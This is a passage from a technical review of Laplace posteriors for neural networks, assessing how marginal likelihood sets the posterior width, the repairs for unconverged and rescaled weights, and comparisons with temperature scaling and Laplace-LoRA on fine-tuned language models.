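where both probabilities are conditional on the inputs. They apply Laplace's approximation to each one. The log density then depends on how adding the pair (x, y) to the training set changes the log-likelihood, the log prior and the log determinant of the curvature. A label that the model can easily accommodate gets a high density.

This requires fitting the network again with the new pair included, so they also propose a version that keeps the trained weights:

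log p(y | x, D) ≈ log p(y | x, ŵ) − ½(log det H₊ − log det H)

H is the curvature for the training set, and H₊ is the curvature for the training set plus the new pair. The argument for keeping the weights fixed is that one extra example among N moves the optimum by an amount of order 1/N.

However, the shortcut can remove the uncertainty it is meant to measure. In the one-weight model with 24 measurements and λ = 1, the correct predictive variance is 1.04, with 1 from the noise and 0.04 from uncertainty about the weight. Refitting the model for each y gives exactly this variance. With the shortcut, the determinants are 25 and 26 for every y, so they only rescale the density by a constant. After normalisation the variance is 1, as if the weight were known exactly. The shortcut can represent weight uncertainty in the shape of the prediction only if the curvature depends on y.

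Rodemann and colleagues report that both versions matched exact answers almost perfectly in simple models with 20 to 100,000 observations. This is a weak test of the shortcut for a model that estimates a single mean, as here, because even with 20 observations the uncertainty about the mean is at most 5% of the noise variance.

Their neural network experiments include only regression. On simulated data whose noise varied with the input, 95% intervals from an ordinary KFAC Laplace posterior contained all the test labels. Intervals from the version with refitting contained 88% of them, and intervals from the shortcut contained 76%. All the reported coverages are multiples of 4%, which suggests a test set of only 25 points, so the differences are imprecise.

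The shortcut had a lower NLL than a tuned last-layer Laplace posterior on seven of eight real datasets. On those seven, the baseline's intervals were much too wide. Its 75% intervals contained at least 97% of the labels, so a method that removes most of the weight uncertainty could easily do better. On the eighth, the liver disorders dataset, the shortcut's 95% intervals contained only 49% of the labels, and its NLL was 5.94, compared with 1.68 for the baseline.

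## Can the marginal likelihood be trusted to set the scale?

Linearised prediction still requires a choice of λ. Using the marginal likelihood to choose it assumes that the Laplace formula is accurate enough for a deep network, and that the λ with the highest marginal likelihood also gives good predictions. Critics dispute both assumptions.

### Weights that are not at a minimum

The formula assumes that training reaches the minimum of the penalised loss. It rarely does, because practitioners use noisy gradient steps and stop when validation performance levels off. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (Antorán, Janz et al., 2022) shows that missing the minimum can badly distort λ.

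Under MacKay's condition, λ‖ŵ‖² = γ, weights that have no effect on the fit can still change the best λ, because they add to the norm. In the earlier example, with curvatures of 100, 10 and 0 and a squared weight norm of 2, the best λ was 0.95. That assumed weight decay had removed the flat component of the weights. If training stops early and leaves a component of 3 in the flat direction from the random initialisation, the squared norm is 11 and the best λ falls to 0.18. The posterior variance in the flat direction then rises from 1.05 to 5.6. In a small regression example, Antorán and colleagues got error bars wider than the spread of the targets.

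Their repair uses the linearised network, whose penalised loss is convex and therefore has a minimum that an optimiser can find.

1. Train the network as usual and linearise it at the weights where training stopped.
2. With λ fixed, find the weights w* that minimise the penalised loss of the linearised network.
3. With w* fixed, choose the λ that maximises the marginal likelihood, using ‖w*‖² in place of ‖ŵ‖².
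4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither w* nor λ changes.

The original network still supplies the mean prediction, and w* is used only to choose λ. In the three-direction example, w* has no component in the flat direction, because removing that component lowers the penalty without changing the linearised predictions, so the squared norm returns to about 2.

Training for longer does not remove the need for the repaired λ. As training continued, the predictions based on the usual λ moved further from those based on the repaired one, which surprised Antorán and colleagues. They also warn that without linearisation there is no convex problem to solve instead, so estimates of the marginal likelihood for the original network can be very biased.

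### Normalisation layers

Batch normalisation cancels any rescaling of the preceding layer's weights by a positive number k. The penalised loss therefore has no minimum, since halving those weights always lowers the penalty. Gradient noise makes the weights grow and weight decay shrinks them, so the final value of k depends on the learning rate and the batch size.

These settings should not affect the error bars, but with a single λ they do. Multiplying a group of weights by k divides the network's derivatives with respect to them by k, and the curvatures by k². For example, when λ = 1, a direction with no curvature and an output derivative of 1 adds 1 to the output variance. If k = 2 and λ stays at 1, the derivative falls to ½ and the contribution to ¼.

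Giving the group its own λ solves the problem. When the weights double, the best λ falls to a quarter of its old value, so the contribution is again (½)²/(¼) = 1. Antorán and colleagues prove that the predictions no longer depend on k if every normalised group has its own precision and the repair above determines all the precisions.

The table gives their test NLL with and without each repair. All four columns use the same mean predictions, so the differences come only from the variance. The first three networks were small enough for the exact curvature, and the last two used KFAC. The U-net reconstructs images, so its outputs are continuous and its NLL can be negative.

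| Network | One λ, trained weights | λ per layer, trained weights | One λ, linearised optimum | λ per layer, linearised optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, digits as point clouds | 0.310 | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Small residual network, digits | 0.252 | 0.236 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| U-net, image reconstruction | −1.164 | −1.703 | −1.793 | −2.240 |
| ResNet-50 with batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 0.570 | 0.567 | 0.190 | 0.194 |
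| ResNet-50 without it, CIFAR-10 | 0.412 | 0.360 | 0.249 | 0.193 |

Using the linearised optimum made a larger difference than using separate precisions in most rows. For the small residual network, it reduced the NLL about fifteenfold. Separate precisions mattered a lot for the U-net but hardly at all for the batch-normalised classifiers.

The KFAC results also show that the repaired λ can be fragile. In a fully normalised network with a dense output layer, the constant terms of the linearised network cancel, leaving J(x)w. When Antorán and colleagues used this shorter form for the batch-normalised ResNet-50, the NLL fell again, from 0.194 to 0.109. The two forms are mathematically equivalent for that network, so the gap probably reflects how well the optimiser solved the linear problem. The shorter form is not valid for the ResNet-50 without normalisation, but it still reduced the NLL from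 0.193 to 0.096, so a lower NLL does not prove that the marginal likelihood is more accurate.

The repairs clearly improve on the naive method. But these comparisons are only between one marginal likelihood and another, so they don't show whether a validation search would have found a better λ.

### The probability of the data and the quality of predictions

Even an exact marginal likelihood might favour a poor λ. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, point out that it measures how probable the training data are under the prior, while users care about how well the posterior predicts new data. We can see the difference by writing it as a sum over the training labels:

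log p(D) = ∑ᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The log marginal likelihood is a sum with one term per label. Each term is the log probability of that label under a model fitted only to the labels before it. The last terms are much like a test on new data, but the first terms, which count just as much, measure how well a model with almost no training predicts.

In the earlier model with one weight and 24 measurements, the variance of the next prediction is 1.040 with λ = 1 and 1.042 with λ = 0.01, so the two models make nearly the same prediction. But if the measurements average close to zero, the log marginal likelihood is about 2.3 lower for λ = 0.01. If the first measurement is also close to zero, it accounts for 2.0 of that difference.

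The preference for λ = 1 does no harm here. Lotfi and colleagues also give an example where the marginal likelihood is higher for the worse model. They generated noisy points from a curve made of sines and cosines up to the ninth order and fitted two models, one with all nine orders and one with only three, giving every coefficient a prior variance of 1. With 100 points, the log marginal likelihood was 53.8 for the smaller model and 28.9 for the larger one, although the larger one fitted the true curve much better. The larger model predicted new points better from about 50 observations onwards, but its marginal likelihood stayed lower until there were 297.

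This example is weaker evidence against the second view than it looks. The true coefficients shrank as the order increased, so those of order nine had a standard deviation of about 0.01, while the prior assumed 1. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the larger model a prior with the right standard deviations, it did well on both measures. The marginal likelihood is meant for learning such standard deviations. Separate precisions could have represented the decline from one order to the next, which a single λ could not.

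For a related reason, the marginal likelihood may favour too large a λ. Suppose the weights that generalise best are large, while some smaller weights fit the data moderately well. A prior wide enough to make the large weights plausible also covers many bad ones, so the marginal likelihood may be higher for a narrower prior that practically excludes the best solution. This bias disappears as the data accumulate. Incomplete training causes the opposite bias, so the two could partly cancel in a real network.

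Lotfi and colleagues then tested the Laplace estimate on 25 convolutional and residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With λ fixed at 100, networks with a higher marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate. As λ fell to 0.1 and then 0.001, the correlation between marginal likelihood and accuracy became increasingly negative, even though λ had little effect on accuracy.

However, Immer and colleagues recommend optimising λ before comparing networks. When Lotfi and colleagues did this, the correlation across all 25 networks was positive, and stronger with a separate λ for each layer. With one shared λ, the correlation among the convolutional networks alone was still negative. These results are a good reason for caution when choosing architectures by marginal likelihood, but they are only indirect evidence about the posterior's width, which affects NLL far more than accuracy.

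### The volume of other modes

The Laplace formula measures the volume of the posterior around one set of trained weights. Lotfi and colleagues show how this can go wrong, using measurements with mean sin(w) and variance 1, and a uniform prior for w between −α and α. The likelihood repeats every 2π because the sine does, so widening the prior brings in more equally good values of w. The share of good values stays about the same, so the true marginal likelihood does too.

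The Laplace estimate includes only one peak, and the share of the prior on that peak halves whenever α doubles. With α = 10π, the prior covers ten periods and at least ten equal peaks, so the estimate is at most about a tenth of the true value. Choosing α to maximize the estimate would therefore give a prior just wide enough to contain one peak. In a neural network, the corresponding error is choosing too large a λ.

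How far this carries over depends on which modes a network has. Reordering a layer's hidden units, together with their weights, gives another mode with identical predictions. A layer with 64 units has 64! ≈ 10⁸⁹ such modes, and the Laplace approximation covers only one. But they all have the same norm, so if they are well separated, including them would multiply the marginal likelihood by the same factor for every λ and leave the best λ unchanged. The sine example is different because its extra peaks lie further and further from zero. To bias λ in the same way, a network would need many good solutions with much larger weights than the ones training found, and such solutions are hard to count.

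### A conditional marginal likelihood

Lotfi and colleagues propose dropping the early terms of the sum. They fit a posterior to the first part of the training set and use it to compute the joint probability of the remaining labels. In the sine-and-cosine example, conditioning on 85 of the 100 points reversed the result, so that it favoured the larger model. For the CIFAR networks, the conditional version correlated positively with accuracy at both high and low values of λ. The largest convolutional networks were exceptions because they were overconfident, and temperature scaling brought them closer to the trend.

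This remedy loses much of the marginal likelihood's appeal because, like a validation search, it needs a posterior fitted without some of the labels. The remaining difference is that it scores the held-out labels jointly, while validation NLL scores them one at a time.

*Bayesian Model Selection* (Kirsch, 2023), a conference poster that responds to this work, treats the difference between scoring predictions jointly and one at a time as central. Suppose a model assigns probability 1 to a coin always landing the same way up, but gives heads and tails equal probability. If 15 held-out tosses all come up heads, scoring them one at a time gives a log loss of 0.69 per toss, or 10.4 in total. Scoring them jointly gives a total of only 0.69, because after the first toss the model would predict heads with probability 1. A deployed classifier doesn't receive the true label after each prediction, so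 the individual scores are the relevant ones for setting the width of its posterior.

Kirsch also shows, with a simple binary regression task, that the conditional marginal likelihood can select the worse model. It fails there because a prior that fits the data badly mainly hurts the early predictions, while a model that cannot represent the true process makes worse predictions however much data it has. A candidate with a better prior but a worse model can therefore stay ahead for a long time, and dropping some of the early terms may not reveal the other candidate's advantage.

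### Generalisation guarantees

A possible defence of the marginal likelihood is that a high value guarantees good predictions on new data. The guarantee would come from PAC-Bayes theory, which, according to Arbel and colleagues, gives the tightest generalisation bounds that take the training data into account. PAC-Bayes bounds limit the expected test loss of a network drawn at random from the posterior. Germain and colleagues derived one in 2016 that becomes tighter as the marginal likelihood rises. If every example's loss is between 0 and b, then with high probability

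expected test loss ≤ b / (1 − e⁻ᵇ) · (1 − p(D)^(1/N))

apart from a small correction for the chosen probability.

Lotfi and colleagues accept the theorem but not the conclusion. The bound concerns the average loss of single sampled networks, not the loss of their averaged prediction. It also requires the prior to be fixed before seeing the data, and optimising λ on the training set violates that condition. Covering k candidate priors adds ln k to the complexity term, and a continuous search covers infinitely many priors.

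For a single λ, the second of these points matters little in practice. Restricting the search to a grid of 100 values fixed in advance would add only ln 100 ≈ 4.6 to a quantity that is typically in the thousands. Even 400 separate precisions with 100 values each would add about 1,840, or 0.04 per example with 50,000 examples.

The more serious problem is that the bound can be too loose to be useful. Suppose a ten-class network has a log marginal likelihood of −0.9 per example and losses capped at 10. The bound on its expected loss is then about 5.9, while assigning equal probability to every class gives a loss of only 2.30. In addition, the theorem applies to the true marginal likelihood, and a Laplace estimate may be far from it.

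### Rescaling ReLU units

Pal and Rai raise a different objection, which applies even to networks without normalisation layers. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights by α > 0 multiplies its output by α. Dividing its outgoing weights by α cancels the change. The new weights define the same function but generally lead to a different λ.

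The smallest example is f(x) = c · ReLU(ax), with a and c positive and only positive inputs, so that f(x) = acx. Let κ be the sum of the squared inputs divided by the noise variance. The derivatives of the output are cx with respect to a and ax with respect to c, which gives the curvature matrix

κ · [c², ac; ac, a²]

with the semicolon separating its two rows. Its eigenvalues are κq and 0, where q = a² + c². Since q is also the squared norm of the weights, the part of the log marginal likelihood that depends on λ is

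½ log(λ / (κq + λ)) − λq/2

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/λ − 1/(κq + λ) = q, which simplifies to λ² + κqλ − κ = 0. The positive solution is

λ = (−κq + √(κ²q² + 4κ)) / 2

With κ = 1 and a = c = 1, q is 2 and λ is 0.41. Doubling a and halving c leaves the product ac at 1, but q rises to 4.25 and λ falls to 0.22.

The effect of the rescaling on predictions depends on the amount of data. The variance of the linearised output at x = 1 is q/(κq + λ), so with κ = 1 the rescaling raises it from 0.83 to 0.95. With κ = 24, λ still falls by about half, from 0.49 to 0.23, but the variance stays between 0.041 and 0.042. The rescaling does more harm to predictions that depend on flat directions, where λ matters most.

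Pal and Rai measured the effect in a classifier with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained on FashionMNIST. They made 20 rescaled copies of the network, multiplying each unit's incoming weights by a random factor. The copies' logits agreed to within 0.00001. For each copy, they fitted a diagonal Laplace posterior and chose one λ by marginal likelihood. The largest λ was 4.1 times the smallest. Predictions averaged over the posterior also differed, and for at least one test image, two copies' probabilities for the same class differed by 0.26.

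The random factors were large, however, and ordinary training doesn't produce such variation. When Pal and Rai trained 20 networks independently, the standard deviation of ln λ was 0.016, compared with 0.356 for the rescaled copies. The NLL varied more between the independently trained networks than between the copies. The rescaling experiment shows that λ depends on more than the function a network computes, but not that two training runs with the same recipe will give substantially different values of λ.

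At a minimum of a loss with one λ for all the weights, every ReLU unit has incoming and outgoing weights of equal norm, because otherwise rescaling them would lower the penalty without changing the fit. At most one of the 20 copies can therefore be a MAP estimate, and the formula was meant only for MAP estimates. But if training with weak weight decay stops far from the minimum, the trained network may also be badly balanced.

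### Balancing the weights

As a remedy, Pal and Rai propose rescaling every network to a standard form before fitting the posterior. For each hidden unit, let s be the norm of its incoming weights, including the bias, and t the norm of its outgoing weights. Multiplying the incoming weights by √(t/s) and dividing the outgoing weights by the same factor makes both norms equal to √(st). In the example with a = 2 and c = ½, the factor is ½, which restores a = c = 1.

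In a deeper network, rescaling one unit changes the norms for units in the neighbouring layers, so the algorithm goes through all the units repeatedly until the factors are close to 1. The posterior, λ and the linearised predictions are the same for every rescaled version of a network, as long as the algorithm always arrives at the same standard form.

Equal norms are one case of the general rule s^(1−β) = t^β, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0 the incoming norms are all 1, with β = 1 the outgoing norms are all 1, and β = ½ gives the balanced form. Each β amounts to a different prior, so Pal and Rai choose it by marginal likelihood along with λ. On FashionMNIST this selected β = 0.25, which also had the lowest test NLL (0.364) of the five values they tried. Without balancing, the rescaled copies had an average NLL of 0.391.

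They have no general proof that the repeated rescaling converges. Lawrence Saul proved it for β = ½ in 2023, and β = 0 and β = 1 need only one pass. For other values between 0 and 1, they rely on their experiments, in which the algorithm always converged within 200 passes.

Their most relevant test for a Kronecker-factored posterior used a convolutional network without normalisation layers, trained on CIFAR-10 in three separate runs. They applied KFAC to all the layers, chose λ by marginal likelihood and predicted with the linearised network. They used no artificial rescaling.

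| Posterior | Accuracy | Average confidence | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFAC, weights as trained | 77.4% | 52.6% | 0.877 | 0.248 |
| KFAC, weights balanced first | 77.3% | 64.3% | 0.734 | 0.130 |

The marginal likelihood produced a much too wide posterior when the weights were left as trained, with confidence 25 percentage points below accuracy. Balancing the weights removed about half the gap. All three runs selected β = ½, the case with a convergence proof.

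λ may not fully explain the remaining 13 points. Pal and Rai averaged the class probabilities with the probit formula, which can lower confidence too much, and KFAC can overstate the predictive variance. A validation search would have compensated for both errors by choosing a larger λ, but the marginal likelihood doesn't depend on the prediction formula or on how good the resulting predictions are.

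The results were better for residual networks. Batch normalisation breaks the symmetry between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, so Pal and Rai applied the method only to a last-layer posterior. On CIFAR-100, the λ from the ordinary marginal likelihood worked well even without balancing, reducing the NLL from 0.88 to 0.76 for ResNet-50 and from 0.83 to 0.71 for ResNet-101. Balancing changed the NLL by less than 0.001 because the trained weights were already close to balanced. It made a difference only after random rescaling, which raised the NLL to 1.04 and 1.07.

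Separate precisions can handle normalisation layers, whereas balancing works only in networks without them. Separate precisions would also compensate for rescaling a whole ReLU layer, since that layer's λ could change to match, but not for rescaling that differs from unit to unit. Neither repair corrects errors in the curvature approximation or the prediction formula.

### An experiment to decide between the two

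The comparisons by Immer and colleagues also varied the weight penalty during training and the number of precisions, so they don't isolate the effect of the posterior's λ. A cleaner experiment would vary only λ. It would train each network once, fit one KFAC posterior with the exact prior, and use a single prediction method, sampling the linearised logits jointly to avoid the probit formula's error. Because the factors' eigenvalues can be reused, one could measure the test NLL over a fine grid of λ and see how far the λ chosen by each selection method is from the best value.

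An experiment would compare λ chosen by validation NLL, by the ordinary marginal likelihood, and by the marginal likelihood with the repairs that suit the network. It should include networks with and without normalisation layers, and its test data should include unfamiliar inputs, because predictions on them depend most on λ. With 10,000 test images, differences of about 0.01 in NLL would be detectable if the losses vary as much as in the earlier two-class example.

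The size of the training set should also vary, because the marginal likelihood ought to be most useful when labels are scarce. Holding out a tenth of 500 labels leaves only 50 for validation. In the two-class example, where λ = 100 had an NLL 0.084 lower than λ = 1,000, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.066, and a search on the validation set would pick the worse value roughly one time in ten. Choosing the scale by marginal likelihood doesn't require held-out labels, so a second set of runs should add them to the training set for that method. If the repaired marginal likelihood came within about 0.01 of the best NLL on every network, holding out labels to set the width would be unnecessary. If it stayed as underconfident as the KFAC posterior on CIFAR-10, it would be better to choose the width with validation labels, even with only 50 of them.

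## Does a tuned Kronecker posterior beat simpler methods?

Even with the best possible λ, a Kronecker-factored posterior may not be worth building. If it only reduces overconfidence, rescaling the logits by a single number could do the same without computing any curvature. And if correlations between weights hardly matter once the posterior has the right width, a diagonal posterior would do as well with much less memory.

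### What temperature scaling can do

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a positive constant T before the softmax. Choosing T involves running the validation set through the trained network once, storing the logits, and picking the value with the lowest NLL. With 5,000 validation images, this takes 5,000 forward passes, compared with 1.5 million for the earlier search over ten posterior widths. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. The division keeps the logits in the same order, so accuracy cannot change.

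In a two-class problem, averaging over a posterior has nearly the same effect as temperature scaling. The probit formula turns a logit with mean m and variance v into m/√(1 + πv/8). If v were 9 for every input, this would be identical to temperature scaling with T = 2.13. The posterior can therefore do better than temperature scaling only if its variance differs between inputs in a useful way.

Suppose a network has a logit of 3 for every prediction, but is right 95% of the time on half its inputs and 80% of the time on the other half. Its NLL is 0.42. The best single temperature, about 1.5, sets every confidence to 0.875 and reduces the NLL to 0.38. A posterior with no variance on the reliable half and a variance of about 9 on the other half would reduce it to 0.35. Swapping these variances would raise the NLL to 0.47, which is worse than with no correction. In this example, temperature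 scaling achieves most of the possible improvement by correcting the average confidence.

The difference between temperature scaling and a Gaussian posterior is larger far from the training data. If multiplying an input by 100 raises its logit from 3 to 300, dividing by a temperature of 2 still leaves a logit of 150 and a confidence of almost 1. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a Gaussian posterior limits confidence in this situation.

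A posterior can also be used to measure how much the sampled networks disagree. This disagreement, called epistemic uncertainty, is usually calculated as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It requires no labels, and temperature scaling cannot provide it because it is always zero for a single network. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on modular arithmetic, where the model has to infer a hidden rule from examples in its input. With a last-layer Kronecker posterior, epistemic uncertainty fell sharply when the model began to generalise, while the average entropy of the individual predictions stayed high. A variational method showed the same pattern.

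### Tempered posteriors

In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian neural networks usually predict better when the posterior is narrower than Bayes' rule implies. Pitas and Arbel (2023), in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, tested this with KFAC Laplace posteriors. They set the prior precision λ by marginal likelihood and then changed the width with a multiplier τ on the curvature:

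covariance = (τC + λI)⁻¹

With τ = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. The posterior is called cold when τ is above 1 and warm when τ is below 1. Changing τ is equivalent to multiplying N by τ. Some other studies also temper the prior, which divides the whole covariance by τ.

Pitas and Arbel used a 22-layer wide residual network for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers, and a smaller convolutional network for FashionMNIST. They trained ten networks per dataset and averaged the predictions of 100 sampled networks. As τ increased, test error fell quickly and then levelled off. The narrowest posteriors, which predict almost exactly like the trained network, were nearly always the most accurate.

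Depending on the dataset, the lowest NLL came from a cold posterior, a warm one or τ = 1, even though λ was chosen using the marginal likelihood. Except on FashionMNIST, a posterior width that improved the ECE also lowered accuracy. Training on randomly cropped and rotated images produced a similar pattern. Temperature scaling would have improved calibration without lowering accuracy.

However, Pitas and Arbel made predictions by running the original network with sampled weights. Linearised prediction would have kept the logits centred on the trained network's, so much of the lost accuracy may come from the prediction method. Their results are strong evidence against combining weight sampling with a wide posterior, but weaker evidence against KFAC posteriors in general.

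They also found that, at the same τ, accuracy differed between networks trained on the same data with the same likelihood. They conclude that tempering does more than correct a wrong assumption about label noise. This is a reason to tune the posterior's width for each trained network rather than reuse a value that worked for another.

### Laplace posteriors for fine-tuned language models

Much of the recent evidence comes from fine-tuned language models, which are often badly overconfident because they are fine-tuned on few examples. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds a trainable product BA, where A has only a few rows and B only a few columns. *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) introduced Laplace-LoRA, which places a KFAC Laplace posterior over these added weights. LLaMA2-7B has seven billion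 weights, and its adapters have about six million.

Yang and colleagues treat the LoRA matrices A and B as separate layers, each with its own pair of Kronecker factors. In an attention layer, A is 8 × 4,096, so it has 32,768 weights. Its output factor is only 8 × 8, but its input factor is 4,096 × 4,096, or 16.8 million entries, which is 512 times the number of weights in A. Storing this factor would cancel LoRA's memory savings, so they keep a low-rank approximation and build it up as the data pass through the model, without forming the full matrix.

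The remaining steps combine the second and third views. They choose λ by marginal likelihood after training, so the method needs no validation set, unlike their temperature scaling baseline. To make predictions, they linearise the model, sample the logits jointly and average the resulting class probabilities. The multi-class probit formula did considerably worse than sampling, possibly because it ignores correlations between logits.

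Linearised prediction is practical here because the tasks are true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, so it requires derivatives for only a few answer tokens. Generating free text would require them for the whole vocabulary at every step.

The choice of λ may have the same weakness Pal and Rai found in ReLU networks, because doubling A and halving B leaves the product BA unchanged.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) reprints some of the Laplace-LoRA results. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the posterior reduced the ECE from 0.310 to 0.074 and the NLL from 3.28 to 0.88. Accuracy fell slightly, from 66.3% to 65.3%. On two easier question sets, the NLL fell from 1.26 to 0.49 and from 0.99 to 0.65, and accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point.

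Most of the improvement on ARC-Challenge could have come from any method that lowers confidence. If the trained model gave every chosen answer a probability of 0.663, equal to its accuracy, and divided the rest evenly among three other answers, its NLL would be 1.01. This constant confidence would account for 2.27 of the 2.40 by which Laplace-LoRA reduced the NLL. The remaining 0.13 means that the posterior's confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the trained model's logits may contain the same information.

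### Laplace-LoRA against temperature scaling

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared nine ways of fine-tuning language models, including Laplace-LoRA, temperature scaling and an ensemble of ten adapters trained from different random seeds. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and averaged the results over four seeds. The table shows the test NLL for the model with eight billion weights. In Winogrande, which has training sets of several sizes, the model must choose between two ways to fill a gap in a sentence. BLoB is a variational method that learns a variance for every weight in A during fine-tuning.

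| Dataset | Training examples | Single adapter | Temperature scaling | Ensemble | KFAC Laplace | BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, extra small | 160 | 3.03 | 0.64 | 2.54 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Winogrande, small | 640 | 2.61 | 0.58 | 1.80 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Winogrande, medium | 2,558 | 1.42 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Winogrande, large | 10,234 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
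| ARC-Easy | 2,251 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Across five model sizes, Laplace had a lower NLL than temperature scaling in 14 of 20 comparisons on Winogrande, but in only 2 of 15 comparisons on the three sets of science questions. On the largest Winogrande training set, Laplace had the lowest NLL of all nine methods for four of the five models.

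The worst Laplace results come from a posterior that is much too wide. On ARC-Easy, the eight-billion-parameter model was right 96.3% of the time but had an ECE of 0.351. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.037 of the ECE. The rest must be underconfidence, which puts the average confidence between 0.61 and 0.69. With linearised prediction, a large enough λ would bring the NLL back to the single adapter's 0.23, so a validation search should not have selected a posterior with an NLL of 0.52.

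Samplawski and colleagues copied each method's settings from its original code and describe no rule for choosing λ in Laplace-LoRA, but they tuned temperature scaling on a validation set. Their results therefore show that a Laplace posterior can fail without further tuning, but not that a tuned one would perform worse than temperature scaling.

Overtraining may explain why the posterior width was so wrong on some datasets, since longer training tends to widen a posterior by making the network more certain of its training labels. Every run used 20,000 training examples in total, which is about two passes over the largest Winogrande set, four over OpenBookQA, nine over ARC-Easy and eighteen over ARC-Challenge. The ECE of the Laplace posterior increased in the same order, from 0.023 to 0.071, 0.351 and 0.429. The datasets also differ in other ways, so overtraining is only a plausible explanation.

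Temperature scaling doesn't seem to have been well tuned on Winogrande either. Its validation set had 30,164 examples, enough to fit a single temperature almost exactly, but the ECE on the small version was still 0.126. The validation examples may have been easier than the test examples, or the optimiser may have stopped too early. With 76% accuracy, a constant confidence of 0.76 would give an NLL of 0.55, lower than that of any method in that row of the table. Laplace's advantage over temperature scaling on many of the Winogrande tests may therefore come partly from a poorly chosen temperature.

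The benchmark also includes Training-free Bayesianization, which sets the width by a different rule. It adds Gaussian noise to a finished adapter and uses the largest noise level that keeps the training NLL within 0.3% of its original value. On the small Winogrande set, its test NLL was 1.87, compared with 0.61 for Laplace. Noise this small did too little to correct the overconfidence on new examples.

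### Corrupted inputs and choosing what to label

A posterior could still be useful if it detected unfamiliar inputs better than a temperature-scaled network. Samplawski and colleagues tested this by adding increasing noise to medical scans and asking a vision-language model yes-or-no questions about them. At the highest noise level, a single adapter remained confident in its wrong answers. Laplace and the other Bayesian methods were much less confident, but temperature scaling was competitive with them.

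They also tested active learning, in which the model chooses which examples people should label next. Starting with ten labelled examples, they trained an adapter, added the ten candidates with the highest uncertainty scores, and repeated the process. Bayesian methods measured uncertainty by the disagreement between sampled models, while single adapters used the entropy of their predictions. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace had a lower NLL than the single adapters. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that so few examples gave a poor estimate of the curvature. Laplace's failure to improve on the single adapters is a serious problem for the argument that Laplace posteriors are most useful when labels are scarce.

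Disagreement between sampled models was also poor at detecting unfamiliar text in tests by Dubovik and colleagues, who used SWAG posteriors over adapter weights. They trained a model to judge whether sentences are grammatical, then gave it text from two other tasks. Total entropy separated the familiar text from the unfamiliar with areas under the ROC curve of 0.73 and 0.74, while disagreement alone reached only 0.58 and 0.64. The same kind of adapter without a posterior scored 0.70 and 0.84, so the posterior helped slightly on one task and hurt on the other. A Kronecker posterior might behave differently, but the result shows that disagreement is not always better than a single model's entropy.

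### Kronecker, diagonal and low-rank posteriors

Earlier comparisons gave little reason to expect a large benefit from Kronecker structure. Lee and colleagues tuned both diagonal and Kronecker posteriors and found that the diagonal ones predicted about as well. Fifen and colleagues also found similar performance. In the tuned comparison by Maddox and colleagues, SWAG's low-rank posterior had a lower NLL than the KFAC posterior, although SWAG's was centred on better weights.

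*Laplace Redux* (Daxberger et al.) compared Laplace posteriors with ensembles, SWAG and variational methods on image classifiers, and with ensembles and temperature scaling on data from new hospitals, regions and users. It concluded that Laplace was competitive in quality and needed much less computation than most alternatives. Because Laplace was only competitive with temperature scaling, these results support it as a low-compute method more than they support Kronecker factors in particular.

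In 2023, Florian Seligmann and colleagues ran a larger comparison of Bayesian methods on the same kind of shifted data. Combining several independently trained posteriors generally improved accuracy and calibration, but not for large fine-tuned language models. The later results for Qwen3 fit that exception. On the small Winogrande set, an ensemble of ten adapters only reduced the NLL from 2.61 to 1.80, while a single temperature reduced it to 0.58. An ensemble has no width to tune, so averaging doesn't help much if its members are all overconfident and make the same mistakes. Applying temperature scaling to the ensemble's average would be a fairer test of the ensemble.

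Dubovik and colleagues compare diagonal and Kronecker posteriors more directly. They write each weight update as ARB, where A and B are fixed matrices taken from the pretrained weights and R is a small trainable square matrix. The posterior covers only R. If R is 64 × 64, each Kronecker factor is also 64 × 64, so the Kronecker posterior stores two numbers per weight in R, compared with one for a diagonal posterior. Keeping R small avoids the large input factors of Laplace-LoRA.

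They chose λ by marginal likelihood for both kinds of posterior and used linearised prediction. The table shows results for RoBERTa-large, an older language model, on the first three tasks and for LLaMA2-7B on the last two.

| Task | Size of R | ECE, diagonal | ECE, Kronecker | NLL, diagonal | NLL, Kronecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical sentences | 16 × 16 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.357 | 0.359 |
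| Paraphrases | 16 × 16 | 0.077 | 0.066 | 0.293 | 0.286 |
| Film reviews | 16 × 16 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.137 | 0.136 |
| ARC-Easy | 32 × 32 | 0.086 | 0.053 | 0.535 | 0.527 |
| ARC-Easy | 64 × 64 | 0.133 | 0.074 | 0.572 | 0.531 |

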